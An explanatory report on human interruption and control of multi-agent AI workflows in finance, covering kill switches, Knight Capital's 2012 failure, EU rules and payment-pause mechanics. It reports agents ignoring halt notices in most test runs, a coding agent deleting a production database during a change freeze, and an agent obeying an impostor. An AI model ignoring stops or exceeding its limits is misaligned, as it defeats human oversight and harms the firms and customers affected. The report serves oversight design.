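# Human interruption and control of multi-agent AI workflows in finance and other high-stakes decisions

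## What it takes to stop an AI workflow, and why finance makes it harder

An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts through software tools, such as a database or a payment system, without a person scripting each step. It pursues a goal by choosing each action based on the result of the last one. A multi-agent workflow divides a task among several agents that pass work and messages to one another. Banks, traders and consumers now use these workflows for financial work, and sometimes the work goes wrong while it is under way. Human interruption is when a person, without being prompted, pauses, corrects, redirects or ends a running workflow.

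When a bakery asks its bank for a €60,000 loan, one AI agent might extract figures from the bakery's accounts, another turn them into a risk score, and a third draft the decision and the letter. An orchestrator, itself an agent or a program, assigns work to these agents and collects their results. Banks already use parts of this workflow. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes a regional bank whose AI tool extracts data and drafts credit proposals for small firms. The tool cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. It extracted financial data with a little over 80% accuracy, so human approvers still had many errors to catch.

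Suppose the first agent reads annual sales of €90,000 as €900,000. The scoring agent receives the figure with nothing to mark it as wrong, and the resulting letter is fluent but mistaken. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this a cascading reliability failure and warn that testing each agent separately does not show that the group is safe. Whoever steps in has to deal with every agent that holds the wrong figure, as well as the one that misread it.

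### Approving, interrupting, shutting down, appealing

People use "human control" for four different acts, and a workflow can allow one of them while ruling out the rest.

A person approves a step at an approval gate, a point where the workflow halts by itself until someone consents. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) gives a recipe in which the workflow drafts a decision, scores its risk and, if the risk is high, waits for a reviewer's approval and comments. The workflow can resume only because the software has saved a checkpoint, a record of the workflow's state. LangGraph, a programming framework, calls the pausing function "interrupt", which is confusing because the designers, not the reviewer, chose the stopping point beforehand.

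A person initiates an interruption. For example, a credit officer checking the live log might see €900,000 next to the name of a small bakery and halt the file before the letter is sent. *AgentScope 1.0* (2025) describes another framework, in which an outside signal cancels the step in progress and the agent's memory keeps the partial output with a note that the user interrupted. The officer can then correct the figure and let the run continue.

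Shutting down is blunter because it turns the lending workflow off for everybody. The bank may want to do this if the same misreading turns up in forty files. It then needs a kill switch, a mechanism that lets a person immediately halt or restrict an automated system. An appeal comes after the decision has taken effect, so it can correct one outcome but doesn't stop the workflow. The baker who was refused a loan, for example, can ask a human to look again. The Financial Stability Board calls this contestability.

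The usual terms for human oversight make similar distinctions. With a human in the loop, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, a person watches and steps in when needed. With a human in command, people decide in advance how much the system may do alone and within what limits. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes oversight by timescale. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs, while systemic oversight reviews results in bulk over days or weeks and leads to retraining or redesign.

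Requiring human approval for every action has two weaknesses. The first is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. An officer who has signed two hundred files with no problems will probably read the next one less closely. Second, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that close oversight can defeat the purpose of using agents, which is to have work done without supervision. A firm that relaxes its approval requirements for this reason relies more on being able to interrupt the workflow.

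### Three conditions for a human stop

A person can interrupt a workflow only if a stop mechanism exists and reaches every agent, which depends largely on how the firm has set up the system. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 documented incidents and concluded that the deployment, not just the model, determines what a person can know, see, stop and undo. In one case, a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's production database during a declared freeze on changes, and the founder found out only once the deletion was complete. Systems with several agents have more gaps in human control. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, observes that the developer, the firm using the system and the operator of the servers can each stop part of it, but none can stop all of it.

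Stopping a workflow also has to be easy, which means the person must notice the problem in time and be able to act quickly. Perez gives the example of a man who fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. His clothing caught in the steps, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. Pilots are trained to decide when to abandon a landing, but only about 3% of unstable approaches end in the go-around that the rules require. An agent's mistake is harder to see than either of these problems because it may be in one of several hundred intermediate steps.

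The power to stop a workflow also has to be appropriately enabled, so that the right people can use it in the right situations without needless stops. Often the person who sees the problem is too junior to act on it. After a 2012 fire, California adopted a rule for its oil refineries that lets any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and lets the qualified operator in charge order one. A bank could copy that rule almost word for word. Control over stopping can also be too loose, so a system needs to check who is giving a stop command. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

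*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a similar list of requirements for the person overseeing the system. To be effective, that person needs causal power over the system, enough knowledge of what is going on, self-control, and intentions that fit the job. Causal power and knowledge correspond roughly to "possible" and "easy". Firms can easily forget about intentions. Someone whose bonus depends on the number of loans processed has a reason not to stop the workflow.

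One estimate of how often these conditions fail comes from Perez, who had two language models code reports from a public database of AI incidents and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases retained. That figure probably overstates the problem, since a run that somebody halted in time rarely becomes an incident report. The breakdown of cases where a stop was possible but absent is more useful. Agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means to stop. In cases of economic harm, the means tended to exist but nobody had clear authority to use them, so an agent that moves money can have both problems.

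### Asking the model to stop, and making it stop

A language model produces text. When an agent "sends a payment", the model writes a request and an ordinary program carries it out using the firm's passwords and accounts. A person can intervene at either step.

A stop message is an instruction to the model like any other, so it works only if the model's next output complies. An external stop acts on the program instead. Software outside the model blocks the next request, cancels a password or cuts a connection, so the stop works whatever the model outputs.

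Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested whether AI agents stop when told to. Agents ran a harmless health check on a server, and after the first or second command a notice told them to halt. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 runs. They never mentioned the notice when it appeared in a command's output. They acknowledged it in all 20 runs when it arrived as a message in the conversation, but still finished the job. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs on the same task when the notice appeared in a command's output.

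A further test covered six models on a simulated task. When asked to stop, they did so in 28 of 120 runs, or 23%. Munirathinam then added a small program that watched for the halt notice and ended the run as soon as it appeared, which worked in all 120 runs. That result is weak evidence by itself, because such a program can hardly fail once the notice arrives. The 23% matters more, as does the variation between models. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, and no other model stopped in more than 5 of 20. Newer models have since surpassed all six and may well comply more often, but a bank would still have to test its own agents to know.

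An agent that obeys a stop message can finish the small step needed to leave its work in order, then report what it has done. It therefore makes sense to send the message first and have an external stop ready a moment later. But the external stop program in the experiment covered only the run it was wrapped around. In a multi-agent workflow, somebody has to place such a stop around every agent, including any that the orchestrator starts during the run.

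### How delay turns into loss

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on far larger dangers than a bad loan, breaks intervention into detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, and notes that stopping the source leaves earlier consequences in place. The same sequence gives a rough formula for a financial workflow:

**loss ≈ rate of loss × (time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to reach every agent) + cost of unwinding**

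| Term | What it means | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of loss | Money lost per minute while the fault runs | Caps on the size and number of transactions; small batches |
| Time to notice | From the first wrong action until a person sees it | Alerts; a live log in plain words; a second system that looks for odd patterns |
| Time to decide | From seeing the fault to ordering the stop | Triggers agreed beforehand; a named person who needs no further sign-off |
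| Time to reach every agent | From the order until the last agent is still | External stops; an up-to-date list of running agents and queued tasks |
| Cost of unwinding | Reversing, repairing and compensating | Checkpoints; a delay before money leaves; prepared compensating actions |

An invented example shows how the terms compare. Agents are issuing wrong refunds that cost a firm €10,000 a minute. Staff need 12 minutes to notice, 5 to decide and 3 to halt every agent, and the clean-up costs €30,000. The total cost is €230,000. Halving the time to halt the agents saves €15,000, and halving the time to notice saves €60,000. A cap that holds the workflow to a quarter of its speed saves €150,000, even if staff respond no faster.

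The formula assumes a steady rate of loss, which is optimistic. If one agent's error feeds into the others' work, the rate climbs and the loss grows faster than the delay. If the rate starts at zero and rises evenly, for example, doubling the delay quadruples the loss. But the agents don't all have to stop at once. If only one agent can move money, cutting it off brings the rate close to zero while the others are still running.

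A circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts activity when a set limit is crossed, removes the human delays. It will also halt some runs that were fine, which the formula doesn't account for. If a firm sets its limits too tight, work will stall, and staff may start switching the breaker off.

### What finance adds

The first difficulty is speed. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off a portfolio before its owner can read the confirmations. When the event is over before anyone can notice it, only limits set beforehand can help. This danger is older than language models. In 2012, staff at the trading firm Knight Capital faced software they could not stop.

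Financial actions are also hard to undo. An editor can delete a bad draft, but a firm that has paid the wrong account can often only ask for the money back. If it has bought the wrong shares, it can sell them, but only at the current price. These new steps are called compensating actions. They offset the original action without erasing it, and they rarely offset all of it.

Stopping a workflow can do damage. Suppose an agent buys €10 million of shares and is about to sell futures contracts to protect against a fall in the share price. If the workflow is stopped between the two steps, the firm is left with unprotected shares, and a 3% fall costs it €300,000. Perez describes the same problem in chemical plants, where the running process controls heat and pressure and operators must shut it down in a fixed order. For a trading workflow, a reasonable sequence would be to block new orders, cancel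 the outstanding ones, and then have a person close or protect the remaining positions. Scheduled tasks and instructions already sent need to be closed one by one.

Financial firms also have obligations to customers that continue when a workflow stops. The baker still needs an answer, and halting a payroll run on the last day of the month leaves people without wages, so the firm needs staff who can do the work by hand. The firm may also have to account for its decisions, and explainability and an audit trail help with this in different ways. Explainability is the extent to which people can understand how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs. An audit trail is a record of each agent's inputs, decisions and actions, kept so that others can reconstruct what happened. The trail would show that the scoring agent received the figure €900,000, but not why the score gave sales so much weight.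 Asking the model may not explain the weighting either, because, as the Financial Stability Board cautions, a language model may describe different steps from the ones it followed. The audit trail is more useful to the person trying to stop a run, because it shows where the error came in, which other files carry it and which checkpoint is safe to resume from.

Finally, other firms react. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) presents a simplified model in which firms' trades grow more alike as their agents respond to the same signals at the same pace and depend on the same suppliers, and less alike as their models and data differ. Gong has not tested the full model against market data, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means a firm's rate of loss depends partly on what other firms do. If agents at five firms sell the same bond on the same news, the price drops faster for all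 five. If one firm stops, the other four keep selling. If the firm that stops had been buying instead, the market loses a buyer when buyers are already scarce.

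## Knight Capital, 2012: trading software that staff could not stop, and the rules that followed

Knight Capital Americas was a US broker-dealer, a firm that trades shares for customers and for itself. In 2011 and 2012 it accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software made unintended trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The software was an ordinary program with no language model, but few failures to stop an automated system have been documented publicly in such detail. Most of the public record comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that closed the case. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

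### What happened on 1 August

Knight's order router, SMARS, received a customer's order (the "parent") and sent it to trading venues as one or more smaller "child" orders. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had once sent child orders too, and a counter stopped it when the parent was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, if anything activated Power Peg, it would keep sending child orders even when the parent was full.

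In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused a flag (a yes/no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed the mistake, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

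The first warning came at about 8:01 on the morning of the launch. As SMARS processed some customers' orders for pre-market trading, an internal system began sending emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of these emails to a group of Knight staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read messages of that type when they arrived.

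After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth still had Power Peg, and the flag switched it on. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but that information never reached SMARS, which kept sending orders.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily held positions such as trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading.

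Staff made things worse when they tried to fix the problem by uninstalling the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Going back to the previous version is a normal response to a bad release, but the previous version contained Power Peg. Flagged orders that were still coming in now triggered the old function on those servers too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. The firm had net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74 it was short by about $3.15 billion, having sold shares it did not own. It had not arranged to borrow those shares, so the sales broke the rules on short selling. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume.

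### Where the 45 minutes went

Knight's $460 million loss works out to roughly $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. The stopping-time model multiplies a rate of loss by the time taken to notice, decide and act, and this figure would serve as a rough rate. It is rough because Knight built up a position during those minutes, at an average of nearly $150 million a minute, and realised the loss on that position as a whole. Some of the $460 million is therefore the cost of unwinding the position. The pace of the buildup must also have changed when the failed fix brought more servers into the loop.

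| Period | What staff were doing | Part of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8:01 to 9:30 | Receiving 97 emails and not acting on them | Noticing, at a time when the fault had cost nothing |
| Around 9:30 | Watching positions build up in the 33 Account | Noticing |
| Most of the next 45 minutes | Searching for the cause; removing good code from seven servers | Deciding, mixed with a wrong action |
| End of the 45 minutes | Stopping the orders | Acting |

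The SEC's order gives no clock times between the open and the stop, so we can only guess how long each step took. But staff clearly saw the symptom almost at once and spent most of the 45 minutes on diagnosis. They didn't need to know the cause to disconnect the router, SMARS, because knowing that the orders were wrong was enough. The average rate of loss suggests that disconnecting it five minutes after the open would have limited the loss to around $50 million.

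The order describes no technical obstacle to switching SMARS off, so a stop was possible. But Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved strangely, no guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and no one clearly responsible for doing so.

Knight's monitoring tools did not help. Its main risk screen, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no alerts and fell behind when volumes were high. It also did not display the limits, so the person watching had to memorize them. The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. At the morning's average pace, the runaway trades would have passed that limit in about a second, too fast for anyone watching a screen to react. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown that halted certain strategies when their losses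 passed a limit.

### The US rule that Knight had broken

A rule meant to prevent this kind of accident was already in force. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. Firms that can send orders directly to an exchange must have controls that block erroneous orders, including duplicates, and orders that exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit. They must also keep a written description of these controls, review them at least once a year, and have the chief executive certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

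Knight failed on nearly every point. Its controls applied before orders reached SMARS, its router, and it did not compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered. Its price cap did not cover orders received before the open for the opening auction, and all 212 orders were of that kind. No firm-wide capital limit could block an order.

When Knight first assessed itself against the rule, staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. After a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by quoting prices from leftover test data, Knight fixed only that system. In 2012 the chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, which is weaker than certifying that it complied, and nobody noticed the difference.

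The provisions that the SEC applied to Knight are mostly about keeping bad orders from leaving the firm. None of them mentions a kill switch, and the SEC instead relied on the general duty to manage the risks of market access, reasoning that this duty includes telling staff when to disconnect. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The accident cost the firm almost forty times as much, so fear of fines can hardly have been the main reason to take such controls seriously.

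### The EU rule: one decision, every order

EU law is more explicit about stopping. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. Article 12 requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, which lets it cancel one faulty program's orders without cancelling all the others.

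Firms asked whether this meant a single button wired to every system they owned. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) answered in *Kill functionality* (2017) that they could instead use a mixture of switches and procedures, provided that a single decision by the firm can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset of them.

| | What RTS 6 requires | What Knight had in August 2012 |
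|---|---|---|
| Who can stop trading | Compliance staff must have access to the kill functionality, or be able at all times to contact someone who has it | A technology team without guidance on when to disconnect |
| Who watches | The trader in charge and an independent risk function, with alerts within five seconds | A screen without alerts, which staff had to watch |
| What stops by itself | After a set number of repeated executions, the system shuts off until a designated person turns it back on | Nothing that covered SMARS |
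| What the firm must test | Its shutdown and continuity arrangements every year; its systems and controls at twice the busiest load of the past six months | Reviews that never considered a fault in SMARS |
| What the firm must record | For each material software change, when it happened, who made it, who approved it and what it was | No written procedure for installing code on SMARS |

Kill functionality alone would not have saved Knight, because it cancels only waiting orders. Knight's orders produced millions of trades, and a router that is still running sends more orders. RTS 6 therefore also requires firms to be able to shut down the algorithm without causing disorder in the market, and to have a plan for the remaining orders and positions. The automatic shut-off after repeated executions is the provision closest to Knight's problem, because it works without anyone having to notice a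 fault or decide to act.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. In 2025 its markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), checked ten firms that trade with their own money. *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that all ten had adequate controls on orders before they left the firm, but it also found organisational weaknesses. Some firms had not recorded who owned a control, some lists of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate them, and some policies were out of date. The FCA later disclosed, in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), that it had required formal attestations from two firms to make sure they improved. These weaknesses resemble those at Knight, where gaps in responsibility did as much damage as gaps in the software, though the sample was small and the FCA relied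 largely on the firms' self-assessments.

A 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets prompted ESMA to review firms' controls, and in February 2026 it published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The briefing is not binding, but national supervisors will use it when they inspect firms. Several passages are relevant to Knight's failure. When a program splits a parent order, ESMA expects the firm to check the total of the child orders against the parent, to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop. Traders must not be able to override hard blocks, which reject orders outright. Firms should consider retesting a system when they change the logic of its kill switch. ESMA also doubts that an IT department, which is who handled the crisis at Knight, has the powers and tools to challenge a trader independently.

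If a firm rents its algorithm from a supplier, it must be able to suspend trading without that supplier's consent or help.

ESMA notes that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI specifically, but the existing duties still apply. Firms should cover AI in their annual self-assessment and be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. They should also set their order limits with AI-generated trading signals in mind, including those from generative models. ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The EU's AI Act currently leaves algorithmic trading off its list of high-risk uses, so the Act's strictest duties do not apply.

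US regulators have made less progress on agents. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives markets, scheduled a panel for 28 October 2026 on whether and how its rules apply when autonomous agents trade for market participants, according to EconoTimes's *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). The agency's chairman, Michael Selig, promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. Traders consider agents that do their job "a long way off", partly because an agent might go rogue, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*.

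### What an order-cancelling switch would miss

Some language-model agents would fall under RTS 6 today. ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if a program sets any parameter of an order, such as its price, quantity or timing, even if a person then approves the order. RTS 6 does not cover an agent that only suggests a trade for a person to place by hand. It also does not cover an agent's emails and payments, because it deals with orders.

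That limit matters for how far a kill switch would reach. Cancelling works well on an exchange because an order is a standard object with an owner and an identifier. It waits in a known place, and the venue will accept an instruction to remove it. Most agent actions have none of these properties.

In an invented example, a firm uses four agents. The first reads the news and mistakes a five-year-old article about a failing bank for a new one. The second starts selling the bank's shares, the third moves €2 million to cover the trades, and the fourth emails clients to explain. A risk officer notices the mistake and uses the firm's order-cancelling switch after 60 of 100 orders have gone through. The switch cancels the other 40, but the 60 completed trades stand, as Knight's did, and so do the transfer and the emails.

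The second agent is also still running. It treats a cancelled order as an ordinary tool result, and may respond by placing the order again or emailing a broker to request the sale. Knight's router could only repeat the same action, but an agent with several tools may find a way around the blocked gateway. The misread article is also still in the agents' shared notes, so the selling could resume the next morning.

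This firm's equivalent of kill functionality would be to withdraw the agents' access to every tool, stop the orchestrator from starting new agents, and freeze the queue of scheduled tasks. These may be separate switches in separate systems, but ESMA's test is still useful because what matters is whether a single decision triggers them all. The firm would then have to correct the shared notes before restarting anything, a step that has no counterpart in RTS 6.

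Other lessons from Knight largely apply to AI agents too. The last control before money leaves should compare the agents' total activity with what a person asked for. A limit of €1,000 per payment would not stop 10,000 payments of €900, which total €9 million. The rule that a designated person must turn the system back on suits agents well, as does the rule about suppliers, because many firms rent their models from outside companies. A likely equivalent of Power Peg is a tool permission that agents no longer use but still have. Knight's failed fix also shows the risk of restoring a misbehaving agent's earlier instructions or model while the workflow is live. The tools and data around the agent may have changed since that version was in use, so it is safer to stop the workflow before restoring it.

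Testing carries over less well to AI agents. A conventional trading program usually responds the same way to the same inputs, so a firm can replay a bad day to see whether a repair works. A language model may take different steps on two identical runs, so a successful replay is weaker evidence that the repair works. An external stop does not have this problem. A firm can trigger it during a simulated busy afternoon and count how many agents are still running a minute later.

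## Pausing a multi-agent payment workflow, step by step

A paused payment workflow usually has to resume because the firm still owes the money, whereas a faulty trading program can be cut off from the market for the rest of the day. The person who pauses the workflow needs to know which payments have already gone out, and the software has to resume without paying anyone twice.

A hypothetical manufacturer owes 40 suppliers $250,000 each, or $10 million in all. One agent matches invoices to purchase orders, a second checks the suppliers' bank details, and a third sends payment requests to a payment gateway, which passes them on to the banks. An orchestrator assigns the work. Halfway through the run, a treasury clerk sees that some of the bank details look wrong and presses stop.

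### Saving the state and picking it up again

LangGraph represents a workflow as a graph of steps called nodes. A designer creates a pause by calling the function interrupt() inside a node. According to LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, the function saves the workflow's state as a checkpoint, returns a message such as "Approve $250,000 to supplier 18?" to the program that started the run, and waits indefinitely for an answer. The checkpoint is labeled with a thread ID. When the person answers, the program calls the workflow again with that ID and the answer, and the run continues. A new ID would start an empty run. The checkpoint should be stored in a database, because one held only in a server's memory is lost if the server restarts.

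An unprompted stop like the clerk's needs a different command, which LangChain's *cancel run* guide describes. The command has two settings with misleading names. According to LangChain's *Cancel Run* reference page, "interrupt" cancels the run but keeps its checkpoints available for a restart, while "rollback" cancels the run and deletes it. Rollback is nearly always the wrong choice for a payment workflow, because the firm loses its record of the run and gets no money back.

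A run can resume only from a checkpoint, and LangChain saves one after each round of nodes, so where a restart begins depends on how much work each node does. If a single node makes all 40 payments and the clerk cancels after the seventeenth, the latest checkpoint dates from before the first payment, and a restart begins at supplier 1. With one node per payment, the restart begins at the first payment that the workflow hasn't recorded as finished.

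### How a pause can cause a second payment

When LangGraph resumes after a pause, it reruns the whole node from the top instead of continuing from the line where it paused. Suppose a node pays supplier 18 and then pauses so that the clerk can confirm the accounting code. When the clerk answers, the node pays supplier 18 again. If the pause happens inside a sub-agent that the orchestrator's node called, both restart, and anything the orchestrator's node did before the call happens twice. A crash after the payment but before the node finishes can also cause a second payment. LangChain recommends putting actions that affect outside systems after the pause or in a separate node.

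The usual second protection is an idempotency key, a label that makes a repeated request harmless. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe stores the result of the first request with a given key. If the same key arrives again, Stripe returns the stored result without acting again. In *API idempotency*, Adyen guarantees that a firm can resend a payment request after a timeout and the charge will go through only once.

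The key must be the same in both runs. If the node generates a random key each time, the gateway treats the second run as a new payment. Building the key from the invoice number avoids this, and also prevents a duplicate payment if a second agent picks up the same invoice by mistake. With a language model, the second run may produce a slightly different amount or recipient. Lead Bank, a US bank that offers payments through software, handles this safely by returning an error if a key is reused with different details.

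Keys also expire. Lead Bank matches them only within a 48-hour window. If the clerk stops the run at 5 p.m. on Friday and restarts it at 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed and a repeated request could pay twice. The workflow should therefore look up each payment's status before resending it. It should also check whether each invoice is still open, because someone may have paid an urgent supplier by hand over the weekend, and a key would not prevent a second payment in that case. LangChain similarly advises rereading prices, stock and policies after any long pause before acting on them.

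If a firm approves payments in a separate banking system, LangChain recommends that the workflow treat the restart only as a sign that the operator has come back, and check the banking system for the approval.

### Getting the stop to every agent

Cancelling the orchestrator's run doesn't necessarily cancel the work it has handed out. The stop has to reach each sub-agent, the queue of jobs that no agent has started, and any outside service already working on a request. In the LangChain forum thread *How to propagate cancellation across multi-level LangGraph agents*, a developer, sudokpr, asked how to do this for agents spread over several servers. The reply included a command that cancels many runs at once, but the caller has to supply the list of runs, and any agent missing from the list keeps working.

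Queued jobs can be slow to respond to a cancel request. In a small open-source library by the developer coding-crashkurse, a cancelled job stays in the queue until a worker program picks it up and checks for the request. This is safe if every worker checks, but the queue will look full for some time after the stop.

Two open standards carry most of the messages between agents and other systems. Agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to call tools, such as the payment gateway, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to delegate work to other agents, possibly at different companies. Both protocols have cancellation messages, but neither guarantees that the work stops.

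| Message | What the receiver must or should do | What the sender learns |
|---|---|---|
| MCP: cancel a single request | Should stop, but may ignore the message if the work is finished or impossible to cancel | Usually nothing, because the receiver should not reply |
| MCP: cancel a long-running task | Must acknowledge the message, but need not stop | That the message arrived; the task may still finish |
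| A2A: cancel a task | Attempts to cancel | The task's updated state, or an error if the task has already ended |

MCP advises the sender of a cancellation to ignore any response that arrives afterward. In a payment workflow, that response could confirm that $250,000 has gone, so the workflow should log late responses but not act on them.

Longer jobs fall under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, which the protocol's maintainers moved into an optional extension in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Cancellation there is "cooperative", meaning that the server controls whether and when to stop. The sender may delete all its records of a task as soon as it requests cancellation. This saves memory, but a payments team needs the task's ID to find out how the task ended. Model Context Protocol's official Ruby toolkit does not force a tool's code to end, so the programmer has to make a long-running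 tool keep checking for a cancel request.

A2A also limits what the caller can see, because it treats the other agent as opaque. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide to the version frozen in March 2026, explains that the caller sees a description of the agent, a task ID and the task's changing state, but not the agent's tools, memory or plan. Suppose the manufacturer asks a supplier's agent to check bank details, and that agent passes part of the job to a third company. The manufacturer can cancel the task it created, but it can't see the third company's task or confirm that it ended. A lack of updates is weak evidence that the work has stopped, because Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* says callers should expect none after they cancel a task, if the agent supports cancelling.

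### Cutting off access to the money

If the message doesn't reach an agent, or the model continues after receiving it, the firm can still block payments at the payment gateway. Every payment request needs a credential, such as a secret key or a short-lived access token. Once the firm revokes the credential, the gateway refuses new requests from any agent that uses it, including agents nobody knew were running. Reid and colleagues recommend this general approach, which limits an agent's actions rather than its reasoning, and suggest that an agent might be barred from transferring money without human approval.

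The firm has to prepare for this in advance. If every workflow uses the same credential, revoking it also stops payroll, so each workflow should have its own. Agents should not hold a spare or be able to issue themselves a new one. Some gateways accept a token until it expires, even after it has been revoked, so a 15-minute token could let payments through for up to 15 more minutes. The clerk also needs separate access, because if the firm revokes its only credential, staff can no longer check with the gateway what happened to the last few payments.

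Revocation affects only new requests. The gateway may already have accepted payments that are due to leave in ten minutes or tomorrow morning, and somebody has to cancel those individually or in bulk. A sensible order for the whole stop is:

1. Revoke the agents' permission to create payments.
2. Cancel the payments that the gateway has accepted but not yet sent.
3. Stop the orchestrator from starting agents, freeze the queue and send cancellation messages to every running agent.
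4. Ask the gateway about each payment whose outcome is unknown.
5. Start recalling the payments that went to the wrong place.

The first two steps protect the money. The third limits other damage, such as emails telling suppliers that their money is on the way.

### Forty payments, seventeen already gone

Suppose the paying agent sends one payment a minute, and each takes three minutes to settle. Once a payment settles, the money has reached the recipient's bank and the sender can no longer cancel it. By 10:20 the agent has sent 20 payments. The clerk presses stop, and the gateway immediately blocks new requests.

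Seventeen payments, worth $4.25 million, have settled, and the firm can get that money back only through a recall or another compensating action. Three more, worth $0.75 million, are in flight, and their outcome is uncertain. The last 20, worth $5 million, are still in the queue and will not be sent. The firm has therefore paid out between $4.25 million and $5 million, and it won't know the exact figure until it queries the three uncertain payments. Resending them would risk paying twice, while treating them as cancelled could leave money in the wrong accounts with nobody looking for it.

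Small changes in the design alter these figures considerably.

| Arrangement | Settled | In flight | Never leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway refuses payments at 10:20 | 17 ($4.25m) | 3 ($0.75m) | 20 ($5m) |
| Clerk messages the agents first, they carry on, and the gateway refuses payments at 10:24 | 21 ($5.25m) | 3 ($0.75m) | 16 ($4m) |
| Gateway holds each payment for 10 minutes before sending it | 7 ($1.75m) | 3 ($0.75m) | 30 ($7.5m) |
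| Gateway holds each payment for 30 minutes | 0 | 0 | 40 ($10m) |

Waiting four minutes to see whether the agents stop costs another $1 million. A 10-minute hold saves $2.5 million if the clerk also cancels the ten payments on hold. Otherwise, those payments go out one by one as their timers run out, even though the agents have stopped. The hold has to be at the gateway, where an agent can't skip it. But it makes every supplier wait longer, and a payment sent late in the day may miss the bank's cut-off.

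In the original design, the agents check one supplier's bank details, pay that supplier and move on to the next. If they checked all 40 suppliers before paying anyone, the clerk could look at the complete list and more easily notice six suppliers sharing one bank account. The clerk might then stop the run before any money had left, though payments would start later.

### What the firm can take back

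*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's "epistemic state", which is its context and accumulated information, from its "world state", which is the change it has made outside. Software can always roll back the epistemic state by cutting the context short, but it can roll back the world state only in part. Restoring a checkpoint from 10:00 returns the agents' notes to how they looked then, without undoing the 17 payments.

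In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. There must be a full record of that state, the person or agent that acted must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A settled payment fails the last two conditions, so the firm can at best compensate for it. Waghmare and Sufi have a separate class for actions that leave a limited difference the firm has agreed to accept, but they caution that having a refund function doesn't prove the difference is limited. For example, a refund won't cover a late fee owed to the supplier who should have been paid.

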